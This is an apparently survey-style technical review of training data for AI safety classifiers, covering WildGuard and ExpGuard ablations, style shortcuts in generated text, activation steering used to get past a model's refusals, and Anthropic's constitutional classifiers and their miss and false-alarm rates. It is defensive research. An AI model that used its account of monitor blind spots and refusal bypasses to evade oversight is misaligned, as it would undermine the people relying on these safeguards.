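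WildGuard's 86,759 training items come mainly from four sources. The first is a set of plain requests written by GPT-4, some harmful and others harmless but suspicious-looking, such as asking how best to "fire away" with questions in a debate. The second uses jailbreak techniques to disguise similar requests. The third is "in-the-wild" prompts from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public collections of chatbot conversations, and the fourth is annotator-written prompts from existing safety datasets. Another 3,501 items are GPT-4 imitations of replies that an early version of the classifier had misclassified.

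The researchers then retrained the model without each source in turn. The table shows F1 for detecting harmful prompts.

| Source removed | Items removed | ToxicChat | OpenAI's test set | Aegis | HarmBench | WildGuardTest, jailbreaks | WildGuardTest, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70.8 | 72.1 | 89.4 | 98.9 | 85.5 | 88.9 |
| Synthetic adversarial | about 40,400 | 71.1 | 75.3 | 90.9 | 86.7 | 77.1 | 84.4 |
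| Synthetic plain | about 31,500 | 75.3 | 73.5 | 90.6 | 79.3 | 85.7 | 89.8 |
| In-the-wild | 1,888 | 60.5 | 69.8 | 90.2 | 100.0 | 84.6 | 88.7 |
| Annotator-written | 9,491 | 71.5 | 71.1 | 79.4 | 99.4 | 84.8 | 86.8 |

Removing the in-the-wild prompts lowered the score on ToxicChat by 10.3 points, even though they made up only 2% of the training set. The score on OpenAI's public test set fell by 2.3 points, while scores elsewhere barely changed, with slight rises on Aegis and HarmBench. The average over five public benchmarks (the four in the table and SimpleSafetyTests) fell from 86.1 to 83.9, almost entirely because of ToxicChat. For harmful replies, the public average fell by only 0.5 points.

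Removing each of the other sources also lowered scores on a test set that resembles it. Aegis uses prompts from HH-RLHF, which also supplied the annotator-written training data, and removing that data lowered the Aegis score by 10 points. WildGuardTest comes from the same synthetic pipeline as the training set, and its jailbreak score fell by 8.4 points without the synthetic jailbreaks. HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, most of them direct requests, so its F1 depends only on recall, which fell from about 98% to 66% without the synthetic plain prompts.

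Rao and colleagues conclude that each source is essential for high performance across tasks. This holds for the averages, but removing any source other than the chat logs raised the score on ToxicChat. Removing the synthetic plain prompts raised it by 4.5 points, which suggests that generated text can make a classifier worse on real chats while improving it on curated tests. Smaller differences may be noise, since ToxicChat scores ranged from 70.8 to 73.8 when the researchers trained six different base models on the full set.

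(The main table in the paper gives an average of 84.8 without annotator-written data. The five individual scores in its appendix average 83.6, which appears to be the correct figure.)

### ExpGuard: more logs and a specialist test

In *EXPGUARD*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a guard model for finance, medicine and law, where technical language can hide a harmful request. They took 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless prompts about them. This produced 19,907 specialist items, about a third of the training set. The rest are 27,887 human-written items and 8,859 items from real users' chat logs. WildGuard had nearly five times fewer chat-log items.

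Their ablation reports an average over six public benchmarks, including ToxicChat, and a score on their own specialist test:

| Source removed | Prompts, public average | Prompts, specialist test | Replies, public average | Replies, specialist test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 93.3 | 78.5 | 92.7 |
| Specialist | 85.1 | 85.3 | 77.9 | 92.0 |
| In-the-wild | 84.1 | 93.2 | 77.9 | 92.3 |
| Human-written | 81.3 | 93.4 | 73.9 | 92.3 |

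Removing the chat logs lowered ExpGuard's score by 1.6 points on public prompts and 0.1 on specialist prompts, while removing the specialist data lowered it by 8.0 on specialist prompts. ExpGuard could still have lost about as much on ToxicChat as WildGuard did. Choi and colleagues give only the average for the six public benchmarks, and a loss of 9.6 points on one of them would be enough to lower that average by 1.6. The small average drop therefore doesn't establish that chat logs matter less for ExpGuard than they did for WildGuard.

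Three training runs of the full model with different random seeds scored between 85.0 and 85.7 on public prompts, and the ablation uses the best run as its baseline. The loss from removing chat logs is larger than this variation, but the 0.6-point loss from removing specialist data falls within it. The 8.0-point loss on specialist prompts is much larger than the variation between seeds, since all three runs scored 93.3 there. Part of this loss occurs because the same GPT-4o pipeline wrote both the training and test prompts.

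ExpGuard has a slightly higher public average than WildGuard, which Choi and colleagues attribute to its larger supply of human-written and in-the-wild data. Results on ToxicChat only weakly support this explanation. ExpGuard's F1 there is 74.7, compared with 70.7 for WildGuard in the same evaluation, but ExpGuard also flags fewer prompts overall, so it has a lower FPR (7.1% versus 9.7%) and misses more toxic prompts (11.9% versus 8.8%). When both thresholds are set to allow 1% false positives, recall is nearly the same, at 54.4% for ExpGuard and 53.6% for WildGuard, which suggests that most of the F1 difference comes from where the thresholds are set. Both models miss nearly half of the toxic prompts at this stricter setting.

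### What removing a source can show

A leave-one-source-out ablation measures how much a source adds to a classifier that already has all the others. If F(S) is the score after training on the set of sources S, the effect of source i is

Δᵢ = F(all sources) − F(all sources except i).

This helps a developer decide whether to drop a source, but it does not measure the source's value on its own. If two sources teach the classifier the same thing, removing one may have little effect even though removing both would make the classifier much worse.

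The ablations in WildGuard and ExpGuard may both understate the total contribution of real traffic, because other parts of their training data also draw on it. To make WildGuard's synthetic jailbreaks, Rao and colleagues extracted tactics from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, then combined two to seven of them in each prompt. The model trained without in-the-wild data therefore still learned from real users' tactics. ExpGuard's human-written portion includes a dataset that draws partly on real jailbreaks.

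Removing a source also makes the training set smaller. This can't explain WildGuard's result on ToxicChat, where removing 1,888 items hurt performance far more than removing 40,400. The smaller size is a bigger problem for ExpGuard, whose human-written data make up 49% of the training set.

Chat logs also change the mix of topics. In Choi and colleagues' dataset, about two thirds of the harmful examples from chat logs involve sexual content, compared with 6% of the harmful human-written ones. Removing the chat logs takes away two thirds of all the sexual examples, so the ablation can't separate the effect of real users' phrasing from the effect of having fewer sexual examples.

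WildGuard has a similar problem with labels. OpenAI's Moderation API, which caught few of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat, supplied the labels for WildGuard's in-the-wild prompts. The "harmful" examples among them are therefore mostly ones that are easy for the API to detect. The "harmless" labels are probably more accurate than the API's low recall suggests, because most traffic is harmless. At ToxicChat's base rate, if a service missed 88% of toxic prompts, only about 6% of the prompts it labelled harmless would be toxic.

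Like the AUPRC figures for OpenAI's classifier, the F1 scores don't separate missed harms from false alarms. The full WildGuard model catches about 91% of ToxicChat's toxic prompts and flags 9.7% of the harmless ones. A fall in F1 from 70.8 to 60.5 could come from a rise in the FPR to about 16% or a drop in recall to about 72%, with the other rate unchanged.

Finally, the large effect on ToxicChat may be specific to one website. LMSYS, the group that hosted the Vicuna demo, also released LMSYS-Chat-1M, so WildGuard's training prompts and the ToxicChat test came partly from the same host. Other guard models have done well without such data. According to Rao and colleagues, Aegis-Guard-Permissive was trained on HH-RLHF prompts, starting from a model trained on red-teaming prompts, yet it scored 73.0 on ToxicChat, more than WildGuard. It scored much lower than WildGuard on WildGuardTest (71.5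 versus 88.9).

OpenAI's nested training sets have a related weakness, since the gain from adding a source depends on what was already in the set. Training on every combination of sources would show how much their effects depend on one another. Four sources have 15 non-empty combinations, and WildGuard took about five hours to train on four GPUs, so training on all of them would take at most about 75 hours on the same hardware. This still would not separate the effect of a source from the effects of its topics or labelling.

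Choi and colleagues also replaced a source instead of removing it. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had written the compliant replies in ExpGuard's training data, so they substituted replies from a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and kept the shares of safe and unsafe labels the same. F1 on specialist replies rose from 92.7 to 94.5, but the average on public benchmarks fell from 78.5 to 74.3. They suspect that the smaller model's style was closer to that of the public benchmarks, many of which contain replies from older or smaller models. The swap is better evidence than any of the removals that the author of the text matters, though the two models may also have written different kinds of harmful content.

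### ToxicChat scores in 2025 and 2026

Newer guard models score higher on ToxicChat, but the benchmark remains difficult. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports F1 scores of 83.5 and 84.5 for its two models, which average 90.9 and 92.1 over seven benchmarks. Both models scored lowest on ToxicChat. *Exstill* (2026) compares several models released in 2025 on the same test items, using the best mode for each. Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B scored 83.1, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 74.0, and Meta's Llama Guard 4 scored 50.9.

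Scores from different papers are hard to compare. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports an F1 of 26 for Llama Guard 4, about half the figure in *Exstill*. It reports a score of 30 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, while Choi and colleagues measured 53.7. These gaps are larger than the effect of removing WildGuard's chat logs, so only comparisons within one evaluation provide much evidence about the effects of training data.

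ToxicChat's labels may contribute to the confusion. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes an audit that found missing replies in the dataset and disagreements caused by its separate labels for toxicity and jailbreaking. If a user attempts a jailbreak and the chatbot refuses, the prompt is harmful but the exchange may be safe. A classifier that judges the whole exchange can therefore be marked wrong for reasonably calling it safe.

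## Generated training text: style markers and lack of variety

Choi and colleagues swapped one Mistral model's replies for another's, and their results suggest that it matters which model generates the text, but don't show why. Generated text can mislead a classifier in at least two ways. It carries the style of the model that wrote it, which becomes a misleading sign of harm if that model wrote only the harmful examples. It may also cover only a few of the ways people express harm.

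### When style predicts the label

Suppose that a developer combines harmless texts by people with harmful texts by a language model. The model always uses the phrase "it is important to note", and the people never do. Suppose also that alarming words appear in 80% of harmful texts and 10% of harmless ones, whoever wrote them. A classifier could flag texts that contain the phrase (the style rule) or texts that contain alarming words (the content rule). In this invented example, the two rules have the following error rates:

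| Texts | Share containing the phrase | Style rule: recall | Style rule: FPR | Content rule: recall | Content rule: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | all harmful, no harmless | 100% | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| Prompts that people wrote | none | 0% | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| Mixed traffic | 30% of each class | 30% | 30% | 80% | 10% |
| Replies from an assistant that always uses the phrase | all | 100% | 100% | 80% | 10% |

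The style rule classifies every training example correctly, so a classifier that has learned it would not reduce its training errors by also learning the content rule. In deployment, the phrase is equally common in both classes and does not help predict harm. The classifier would miss every harmful prompt that a person wrote and flag every reply from the assistant. Testing it on a held-out part of the same dataset would not reveal the problem, because the phrase predicts the label there too.

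Real style markers are weaker than this, and real classifiers combine them with content, but the effect does occur. In an early example, *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (Su, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) trained detectors on true articles by people and fake articles by both people and ChatGPT. On its set of celebrity news, each of the ten detectors recognised at least 97.9% of ChatGPT's fakes, but only 56% to 78% of the human ones.

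To test whether ChatGPT's fakes were just easier to recognise as false, the researchers had ChatGPT paraphrase true articles. The detectors did much worse on the paraphrases than on the originals because they were treating ChatGPT's style as a sign of falsehood. People had written half of the fake articles, but this didn't prevent the problem, because the training data still contained no true articles in ChatGPT's style.

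The generated style also remained detectable with better prompts. When Su and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a fake article without further detail, the results scored 1% to 3% on MAUVE, a measure of how closely two collections of text resemble each other. Giving ChatGPT the title and description of an existing fake article raised the score to about 72%. The detectors achieved their near-perfect results on these more realistic fakes.

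### Generated text and confidence

A classifier can pick up a generator's style even when the style does not predict the label. In *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this to identify classifiers trained on generated text. They hypothesised that such a classifier would be more confident on generated text, and less confident on real text, than one trained only on real data.

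Their simplest test needs only the classifier's outputs. The auditor sends it n generated texts x₁, …, xₙ with known labels y₁, …, yₙ, and averages the probability C that it gives to each correct label:

average confidence = (1/n) Σ C(xᵢ)_{yᵢ}.

If the average exceeds a threshold, the auditor concludes that the training data included generated text. To set the threshold, the auditor trains 20 reference classifiers, half on real data alone, and picks the value that best separates the two groups. With 200 queries, training the reference classifiers costs less than $2.

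Wu and colleagues tried this on small language models that classified film reviews by sentiment, news articles by topic, and emails as spam or not spam. The generated text came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral and ChatGLM3. Half of the classifiers had been trained only on real data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the audit's average accuracy.

| Generated part of the training data | 200 generated queries | 200 real queries |
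|---|---|---|
| All of it, from one model | 88.2% | 93.2% |
| 10% to 100%, from one model | 86.8% | 67.5% |

(For the real queries, the audit used the entropy of the classifier's output, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, because this worked better than confidence.)

Across all three training scenarios, including one that mixed text from all four models, the test with generated queries was right 86.8% of the time. An auditor with access to the classifier's parameters, who could optimise the queries instead of picking them at random, was right 94.4% of the time.

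The researchers matched the two kinds of classifier for accuracy on real test data, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have distinguished them. Accuracy on generated text was also less useful than confidence for distinguishing them, probably because the generated texts were easy for both kinds to classify. A model asked to write a positive or negative review tends to produce a very typical one.

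In the first row of the table, every class consisted of generated text, so its style could not reveal the label as it does in the fake-news case. The classifiers still behaved differently on generated text than on human-written text. Generating both classes with the same model therefore removes one shortcut, but a classifier's behavior can still depend on whether a person or a model wrote the text.

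None of these tasks was safety classification, and the accuracy of an audit does not show how large the differences in confidence were. But if a guard model behaves similarly, it will give real harmful texts lower scores than generated ones. A developer who uses generated harmful texts to choose the threshold will then set it too high, and the guard model will miss more real harmful texts than the developer expects.

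### Few ways of expressing harm

Generated text is also repetitive. *So let's replace this phrase with insult...* (2025) compares human and generated toxic text as training data for detoxification models, which rewrite offensive sentences politely. Every model trained on generated text did worse than the one trained on human text. The study attributes this mainly to a lack of variety in the insults. One generator, Qwen3-32B, used the same swear word more than 15,000 times, over twice as often as the most common insult in the human data. A classifier trained on such text could learn to detect that word and still miss many others, although the study did not involve classifiers.

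Whole synthetic conversations also vary less than real ones. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) measured how much pairs of texts overlap in their two-word sequences. The average overlap was 0.0037 for real data and 0.012 for fully synthetic chats, about three times as much. The synthetic chats also formed several dense clusters separate from the real data.

### Steering a model to write harmful examples

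Safety training makes harmful examples harder to generate because a well-trained model refuses to write them. Developers can get around these refusals with activation steering, which changes the model's activations while it writes. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text produced this way can train detectors for four faults: toxicity, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts), hallucination, and unfaithfulness to a source document.

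For each fault, the researchers took 128 pairs of examples, one with the fault (x⁺) and one without (x⁻), and recorded the model's activations h on each. In the simplest of their four methods, the steering vector is the average difference:

v = (1/128) Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)].

They then gave an ordinary prompt to OLMo-2, in versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and added λv to h at every layer and every generation step. A larger λ pushes the model harder towards the fault.

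The researchers measured diversity within each reply by the variety of its vocabulary. Across a set of replies, they counted distinct four-word sequences and measured how much a compression program could shrink the text, since repetitive text shrinks more. Stronger steering produced more of the fault but made the replies less coherent and usually less diverse. Diversity by the compression measure fell as λ rose in seven of the eight combinations of fault and model size.

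To test the text as training data, they replaced the faulty replies in an existing training set with steered ones from the smaller model, kept the good replies, and fine-tuned a Mistral model as the detector. One baseline used the original faulty replies, and another used replies to prompts that explicitly asked for the fault. Four methods and seven values of λ gave 28 steered versions per fault. The scores are AUROC on the test data.

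| Fault | Original replies | Prompted replies | Best steered replies | Steered versions that beat prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 of 28 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 of 28 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 19 of 28 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0 of 28 |

Deshpande and colleagues conclude that steering beats prompting for three of the four faults. The evidence is good for unfaithfulness, where the best version closed about half of the gap between prompted and original replies. For sycophancy, it closed about a fifth. The advantage on hallucination is tiny and depends on choosing the best of 28 test scores. The version with the highest validation score got 0.988 on the test, just below prompting.

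The larger result is that both kinds of generated text fell far short of the original replies on three of the faults. Lack of variety may be part of the reason, but the design also allows the style shortcut. The faulty replies in the steered training sets all came from OLMo, while the good ones came from the original datasets. A detector could therefore learn to recognise OLMo's style, or the damage that steering does to it, which would not help on test replies that OLMo did not write. Length could be another false clue, because the prompts for sycophantic and toxic replies specified no more than two sentences, while steered replies could run to 256 tokens. Using OLMo for the good replies as well, either unsteered or steered away from the fault, would help to separate the effect of style from that of lack of variety.

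The evidence that diversity itself matters is modest. The researchers looked for a measure that would predict a detector's AUROC without training the detector, and they recommend the harmonic mean of the replies' coherence, their diversity, and how strongly they show the fault. With the four-word measure of diversity, this mean's correlation with AUROC ranged from 0.27 to 0.43 across the faults. Without diversity, the correlation ranged from −0.05 to 0.38. Coherence alone predicted AUROC much better for three faults (0.60 to 0.88), but its correlation for sycophancy was −0.69, so a developer could not rely on it for a new fault.

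These results do not test the main expected benefit of self-generated data, because the detectors were trained on OLMo's text but judged replies from existing datasets, not from OLMo. A detector that monitored OLMo itself might benefit from training on text in OLMo's style, provided that the style appeared in both classes.

### When training on generated data provably works

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, give mathematical conditions under which a classifier trained on generated data will work on real data. They assume that the same input has the same label probabilities in both, which rules out concept shift. Success then depends on whether the generated data cover the real data.

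Write p(x) for the frequency of an input in real data and q(x) for its frequency in generated data. The first condition is overlap of support: any region that real inputs reach with positive probability must also have positive probability under the generator. The second is that the ratio w(x) = p(x)/q(x) must not be too large. If e(x) is the classifier's extra chance of error on x, compared with the best possible classifier, and w(x) never exceeds W, then

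extra error on real data = Σ p(x)e(x) = Σ q(x)w(x)e(x) ≤ W × extra error on generated data.

Suppose a kind of request makes up 1% of traffic but only 0.1% of the generated data. Then W is at least 10, and an extra error of 0.5% on generated data could mean an extra 5% on real data.

Odunlami and colleagues prove that when w is bounded, training on generated data has the same kind of guarantee as training on real data. If the model can represent the right answer, their bound on the extra error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of training examples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. They also show that if w is unbounded but the average of w² over the generated data is finite, the bound shrinks as n^(−1/8), and halving it takes 256 times as much data.

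The guarantee does not hold without overlap. A sufficiently flexible classifier can be almost perfect on generated data and wrong about nearly everything in the region that the generator misses. More generated data cannot expose these errors, because none of it falls in that region. OpenAI's WDAT method was meant to reduce the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, but a small distance does not solve the problem, because distributions can be very close without overlapping at all.

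The style shortcut fits this account. If all the harmful text in a training set is generated and all the harmless text is written by people, the set has no human-written harmful text and no generated harmless text, so training does not constrain how the classifier labels either kind. Importance weighting, which makes some training examples count more than others, cannot fix this because there are no examples of either kind to weight.

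Even without overlap, the classifier's extra error can be bounded if neither its log-odds nor the true log-odds of the label can change too quickly between nearby inputs. Suppose the classifier is right about a generated example, with log-odds of 6, and the true log-odds are 4. If each can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, the classifier's answer cannot flip within 3 units, and the correct answer cannot flip within 2. The classifier is therefore right about every input in the neighbourhood less than 2 units from the example. The extra error is at most the probability that a real input falls outside all such neighbourhoods.

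In their main experiment, the researchers had a model caption 10,400 photographs of big cats and bears, then gave the captions to four image generators, which produced 32,200 counterparts. A classifier could tell real images from generated ones almost perfectly, which suggests that the two barely overlap. The researchers also trained a classifier on correctly labelled generated images and wrongly labelled real ones. It had an error rate of up to 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones.

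Among 90 ordinary networks trained only on generated images, those with lower error on generated images generally had lower error on real ones too (r² was up to 0.92, depending on the generator). So training on generated data often works tolerably even where generated and real data barely overlap and no guarantee has been shown to apply.

It is unclear how well this carries over to text. A language model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every possible text some probability, so the supports formally overlap. But a particular user's misspelt, half-finished request may be so improbable that W is enormous and the bound is useless.

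### Remedies and the evidence for them

The most direct remedy for the style shortcut is to have the same model write both classes, as Anthropic did for its constitutional classifiers. Su and colleagues tried a version of this by adding ChatGPT's paraphrases of true articles to the training data. They report that this improved accuracy on both human-written and generated news and narrowed the accuracy gap between them.

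In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to hate speech. They asked eight language models for short monologues in which a character expresses positive or negative views of one of 34 identity groups. Several models then judged whether each text was hateful, so the labels did not depend on the prompt alone, unlike those in OpenAI's failed bulk generation.

The characters were meant to add variety. The researchers started with 457,000, some inferred from hateful posts on the forum 4chan and the rest taken from a general collection. They chose 2,285 of these by repeatedly adding the character least similar to any already chosen. The average distance between each character and its nearest neighbour was 0.415, compared with 0.312 for a random selection.

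Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on the resulting data raised its average F1 on four outside benchmarks from 70.7 to 78.4. The fine-tuned model beat Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier based on the same model, on three of them. This shows that generated text can train a competitive classifier, but not how much generating both classes helped. One of the four benchmarks also consists of generated text. Positive monologues about identity groups are a useful contrast to hateful ones, but they are a small part of the harmless text a monitor would process.

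Using several generators should reduce the influence of any one model's style. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) reports that using more source models reduced the loss of variety in language models fine-tuned on synthetic text. Zhang and colleagues found that it made their data more varied too, but they warn that a classifier may learn each generator's quirks. In an older hate-speech dataset, GPT-4's texts were coherent and formulaic, while OPT's contained fragments and pieces of the prompt. If the models differ in how often they produce hateful text, those quirks again predict the label.

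Another option is to have a model rewrite real texts instead of inventing new ones. In *Generative Data Refinement*, rewritten texts overlapped with one another about as little as the originals did (0.0038 compared with 0.0037). When Wu and colleagues plotted generated and real texts, paraphrased news articles mixed with real ones, while film reviews written from scratch formed a separate group. But rewriting preserves variety only in what the model keeps from the original. If the model has to add insults, for example, it may use the same few each time.

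Developers can also remove the giveaway features. Su and colleagues reduced the bias of two simple detectors by training them on a selected subset of linguistic features. Deleting particular words is less promising for larger classifiers, which can use many other clues. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that activation probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes also relied on how instructions were phrased, which a word filter would not change. And "kill" also appears in real threats, so deleting it would remove a useful clue.

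There is little evidence that any of these remedies is sufficient for a safety classifier. A developer can at least test for the shortcut by measuring recall on human-written harmful text and FPR on harmless text from the generator, the two combinations missing from the flawed training set.

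## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers: generated training data and production traffic

Anthropic trains its constitutional classifiers largely on generated text and has published how often they refuse requests in its production traffic. Few developers have reported both. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results and describes separate classifiers for prompts and replies. In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues kept the generated training data and redesigned most of the rest of the system.

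### From written rules to training text

The constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that describe harmful and harmless content. The version used for the main 2025 results targets only chemical weapons. Its rules on harmful content cover acquiring, producing and weaponising the chemicals under the tightest treaty controls. Its rules on harmless content cover safe chemistry (such as the chemistry of baking), ordinary topics (such as gardening) and harmful requests unrelated to chemistry (such as making a fake ID). Fake IDs count as harmless here because the classifier only has to detect chemical-weapons content. Some of the ordinary topics, such as "Purification of natural gas", reuse words from the rules on harmful content. This should stop the classifier from treating words like "purification" as signs of harm.

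The training text comes from a helpful-only model, a language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. It writes queries on the topics in the rules, then harmful and harmless replies to each query. It occasionally refuses anyway, so another model finds and removes the refusals, which could otherwise enter the training set labeled as harmful.

The researchers then made variants of these texts by translating and paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), and applying known attack techniques, sometimes several at once. This makes the wording more varied, but it can't add harmless topics that the rules left out.

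The training set also includes a pool of harmless prompts and replies, which Anthropic collected from external contractors rather than from production data. Because everything in this pool is harmless, the classifier could learn to treat the contractors' style as a sign of safety.

An earlier prototype was also trained on model-generated attacks and on harmless requests about similar subjects. Sharma and colleagues left this data out when training the chemical-weapons classifiers because its "benign" examples were so close to the rules for harmful content that they added noise.

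Real users' text did help set the thresholds. The researchers chose the pair of thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false-positive rates below fixed limits on WildChat and on OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. For example, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false-positive rate on WildChat conversations with several turns.

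### How close the replies are to the guarded model's own

Text from a helpful-only model falls between self-generated data and other-model data. If the helpful-only model and the guarded model share pretraining, they will have similar knowledge, vocabulary and formatting, so their replies to a question about baking may be hard to tell apart.

The guarded and helpful-only models differ most on dangerous requests. The guarded model usually refuses, adds warnings or leaves out details, while the helpful-only model answers in full. The guarded model produces seriously harmful replies mainly when an attack has succeeded, and attacks can change the quality of a reply as well as its content. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly under normal conditions, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks. The harmful replies that a classifier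 meets in deployment may therefore be less competent and stranger than the ones it trained on.

This difference could make detection harder or easier. Sharma and colleagues found that their output classifiers did better on replies to unfamiliar attacks than to familiar ones. They suspect the unfamiliar attacks damaged the replies more and made them look more suspicious. Neither paper compares a classifier trained on helpful-only replies with one trained on the guarded model's own replies, so the size of the effect is unknown.

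### Scoring a reply before it is finished

The output classifier has to stop a harmful reply while the model is still writing it, but each training example has only one label, y, for the whole reply (1 if harmful, 0 if harmless). Sharma and colleagues trained the classifier to predict this label after every token. For a reply of T tokens, the loss is

L = λ · L_NTP + Σ L_BCE(y, p_k), summed over k = 1, …, T,

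where p_k is the classifier's estimate, after k tokens, that the full reply will be harmful. The binary cross-entropy, L_BCE(y, p) = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), is large when the estimate is confident and wrong. L_NTP is the usual loss for predicting the next token. It acts as a regulariser, with λ setting its weight.

There are two natural ways to turn the classifier's raw scores z_k into p_k. One uses the current score alone, σ(z_k). The other uses the highest score so far, which better matches deployment, where a single score above the threshold ends the reply. But the highest score depends on only one token, so training on it can be unstable. The researchers therefore moved gradually from the first to the second:

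p_k = (1 − ω) σ(z_k) + ω max_{j ≤ k} σ(z_j),

with ω rising from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

Suppose a harmless reply has four tokens, with scores of 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The cross-entropy terms add up to 1.64 if each token counts separately, and to 3.72 if the 0.7 replaces the lower scores after it. Late in training, an isolated spike therefore raises the loss much more, which is appropriate because the spike would interrupt a harmless reply.

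The loss has a weakness when harmful and harmless replies begin the same way. If a share α of the training replies with a given opening turn out to be harmful, the cross-entropy for that opening is lowest at a score of p = α. If half of them are harmful, the classifier learns to score the opening 0.5, even if nearly all replies with that opening are harmless in deployment.

### Errors on different harmless text

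The chemical-weapons classifiers, which Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, guarded a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The guarded system blocked 95% of attacks in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. Their false alarms varied greatly with the test population:

| Test population | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 5,000 | 0.38 points more refusals |
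| WildChat conversations about chemistry | 1,000 | 3.4 points more refusals |
| MMLU chemistry questions | not given | 1.50% FPR |
| GPQA chemistry questions | not given | 26.05% FPR |

The first figure is a difference of about 19 conversations. If the classifiers can only add refusals, its standard error is

√(0.0038 × 0.9962 / 5,000) ≈ 0.00087, or 0.087 percentage points.

This gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.21 to 0.55 points, or 10 to 28 conversations. Another sample of the same traffic could easily have given a figure a third higher or lower.

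The calculation assumes that the researchers judged both systems on the same replies. If they had generated new replies for each system, the model's own refusals would also have varied. With a baseline refusal rate of 2%, for instance, the uncertainty would be more than half a percentage point either way, and the interval would include zero.

The average is also a poor guide to specialists' experience, because a small group barely affects it even with a false-alarm rate of 26.05%. If errors were independent, someone who asked ten questions at that rate would have about a 95% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with less than 4% for ten conversations at the average rate.

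The WildChat figure is probably more realistic for everyday chemistry, because chemists don't usually ask exam questions. It is about nine times the overall increase, and its 95% interval, roughly 2.3 to 4.5 points, lies well above the interval for general traffic. The sample could include questions about household chemicals and schoolwork, so the rate for professional chemists may be higher.

The 0.38-point figure applies to one narrow set of rules. With rules covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic. The prototype, which the researchers had tuned for robustness, refused about 44% of that traffic.

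### What harmless rules and larger classifiers add

To test the value of harmless rules, Sharma and colleagues retrained the classifiers without the text those rules had generated, keeping the contractors' harmless pool in both versions. Including the rule-generated text improved robustness, the share of attacks caught at a fixed limit on false alarms, by more than 40%. A classifier that flags harmless chemistry as weapons-related needs a higher threshold to stay within the limit, so it misses more attacks.

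Ordinary harmless text from contractors did not make up for the removal of generated harmless cases tied to the rules. This is some of the paper's best evidence about training sources, but removing those cases also made the training set smaller, and the experiment had no comparison that replaced them with an equal amount of extra contractor text.

Removing any one group of harmless rules also reduced performance, especially for the output classifier. No single group was the most important for both classifiers. In preliminary work, the researchers reduced false positives by finding topics that a classifier wrongly refused, adding them to the harmless rules and retraining. Developers could use refusals on real traffic to find such topics, even without adding real conversations to the training set.

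Fine-tuning worked best when it started from a base model, which has had no training as an assistant. Starting from a model with harmlessness training gave worse results, probably because that training had already instilled a different definition of harm. For example, the model may have learned to treat every discussion of explosives as harmful, while the classifier's rules cover only chemical weapons.

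The researchers tested classifiers of five sizes on the same data. Larger classifiers caught more attacks at the same limit on false alarms, and at a fixed level of robustness they generally flagged fewer chemistry questions from MMLU and GPQA. The researchers conclude that many false alarms on specialist questions come from limited ability, which better models can fix. But the chemistry comparison fixed robustness at only 20%, so it doesn't show how much size reduces false alarms at the much higher level that a deployed classifier needs.

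Another possible explanation is that the rules have gaps. Most of the harmless chemistry rules describe household, school or introductory topics, so the classifier may have learned to associate advanced chemistry with weapons. Researchers could test this by adding harmless graduate-level questions to the training data while keeping the classifier's size fixed.

### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues trained their classifiers on synthetic data from the same pipeline, with rules covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the final system, a linear probe screens every exchange by reading Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. For that traffic, the system combines the two raw scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's.

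In the experiments that led to this design, the researchers trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with soft labels, which can take any value between 0 and 1, instead of hard labels, which are either 0 or 1. The soft labels were scores from a larger classifier that the researchers had fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. Soft labels can show which cases are ambiguous, but they also pass on the larger classifier's mistakes. The original hard labels worked about as well, and using more than about a quarter of the training examples did not improve the probe.

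The new loss deals with the problem of shared openings. It first averages the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger a false alarm. Writing z̄_t for this average, the loss is

L = Σ w_t L_BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), with w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ_u exp(z̄_u).

A position with an average score of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with an average score of −3. The probe can therefore give a harmless opening a low score while adding almost nothing to the loss, even if the reply later becomes harmful. In a harmless reply, any confident false alarm dominates the loss. When every probe was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, averaging and weighting each reduced the success rate of attacks, and using both reduced it further.

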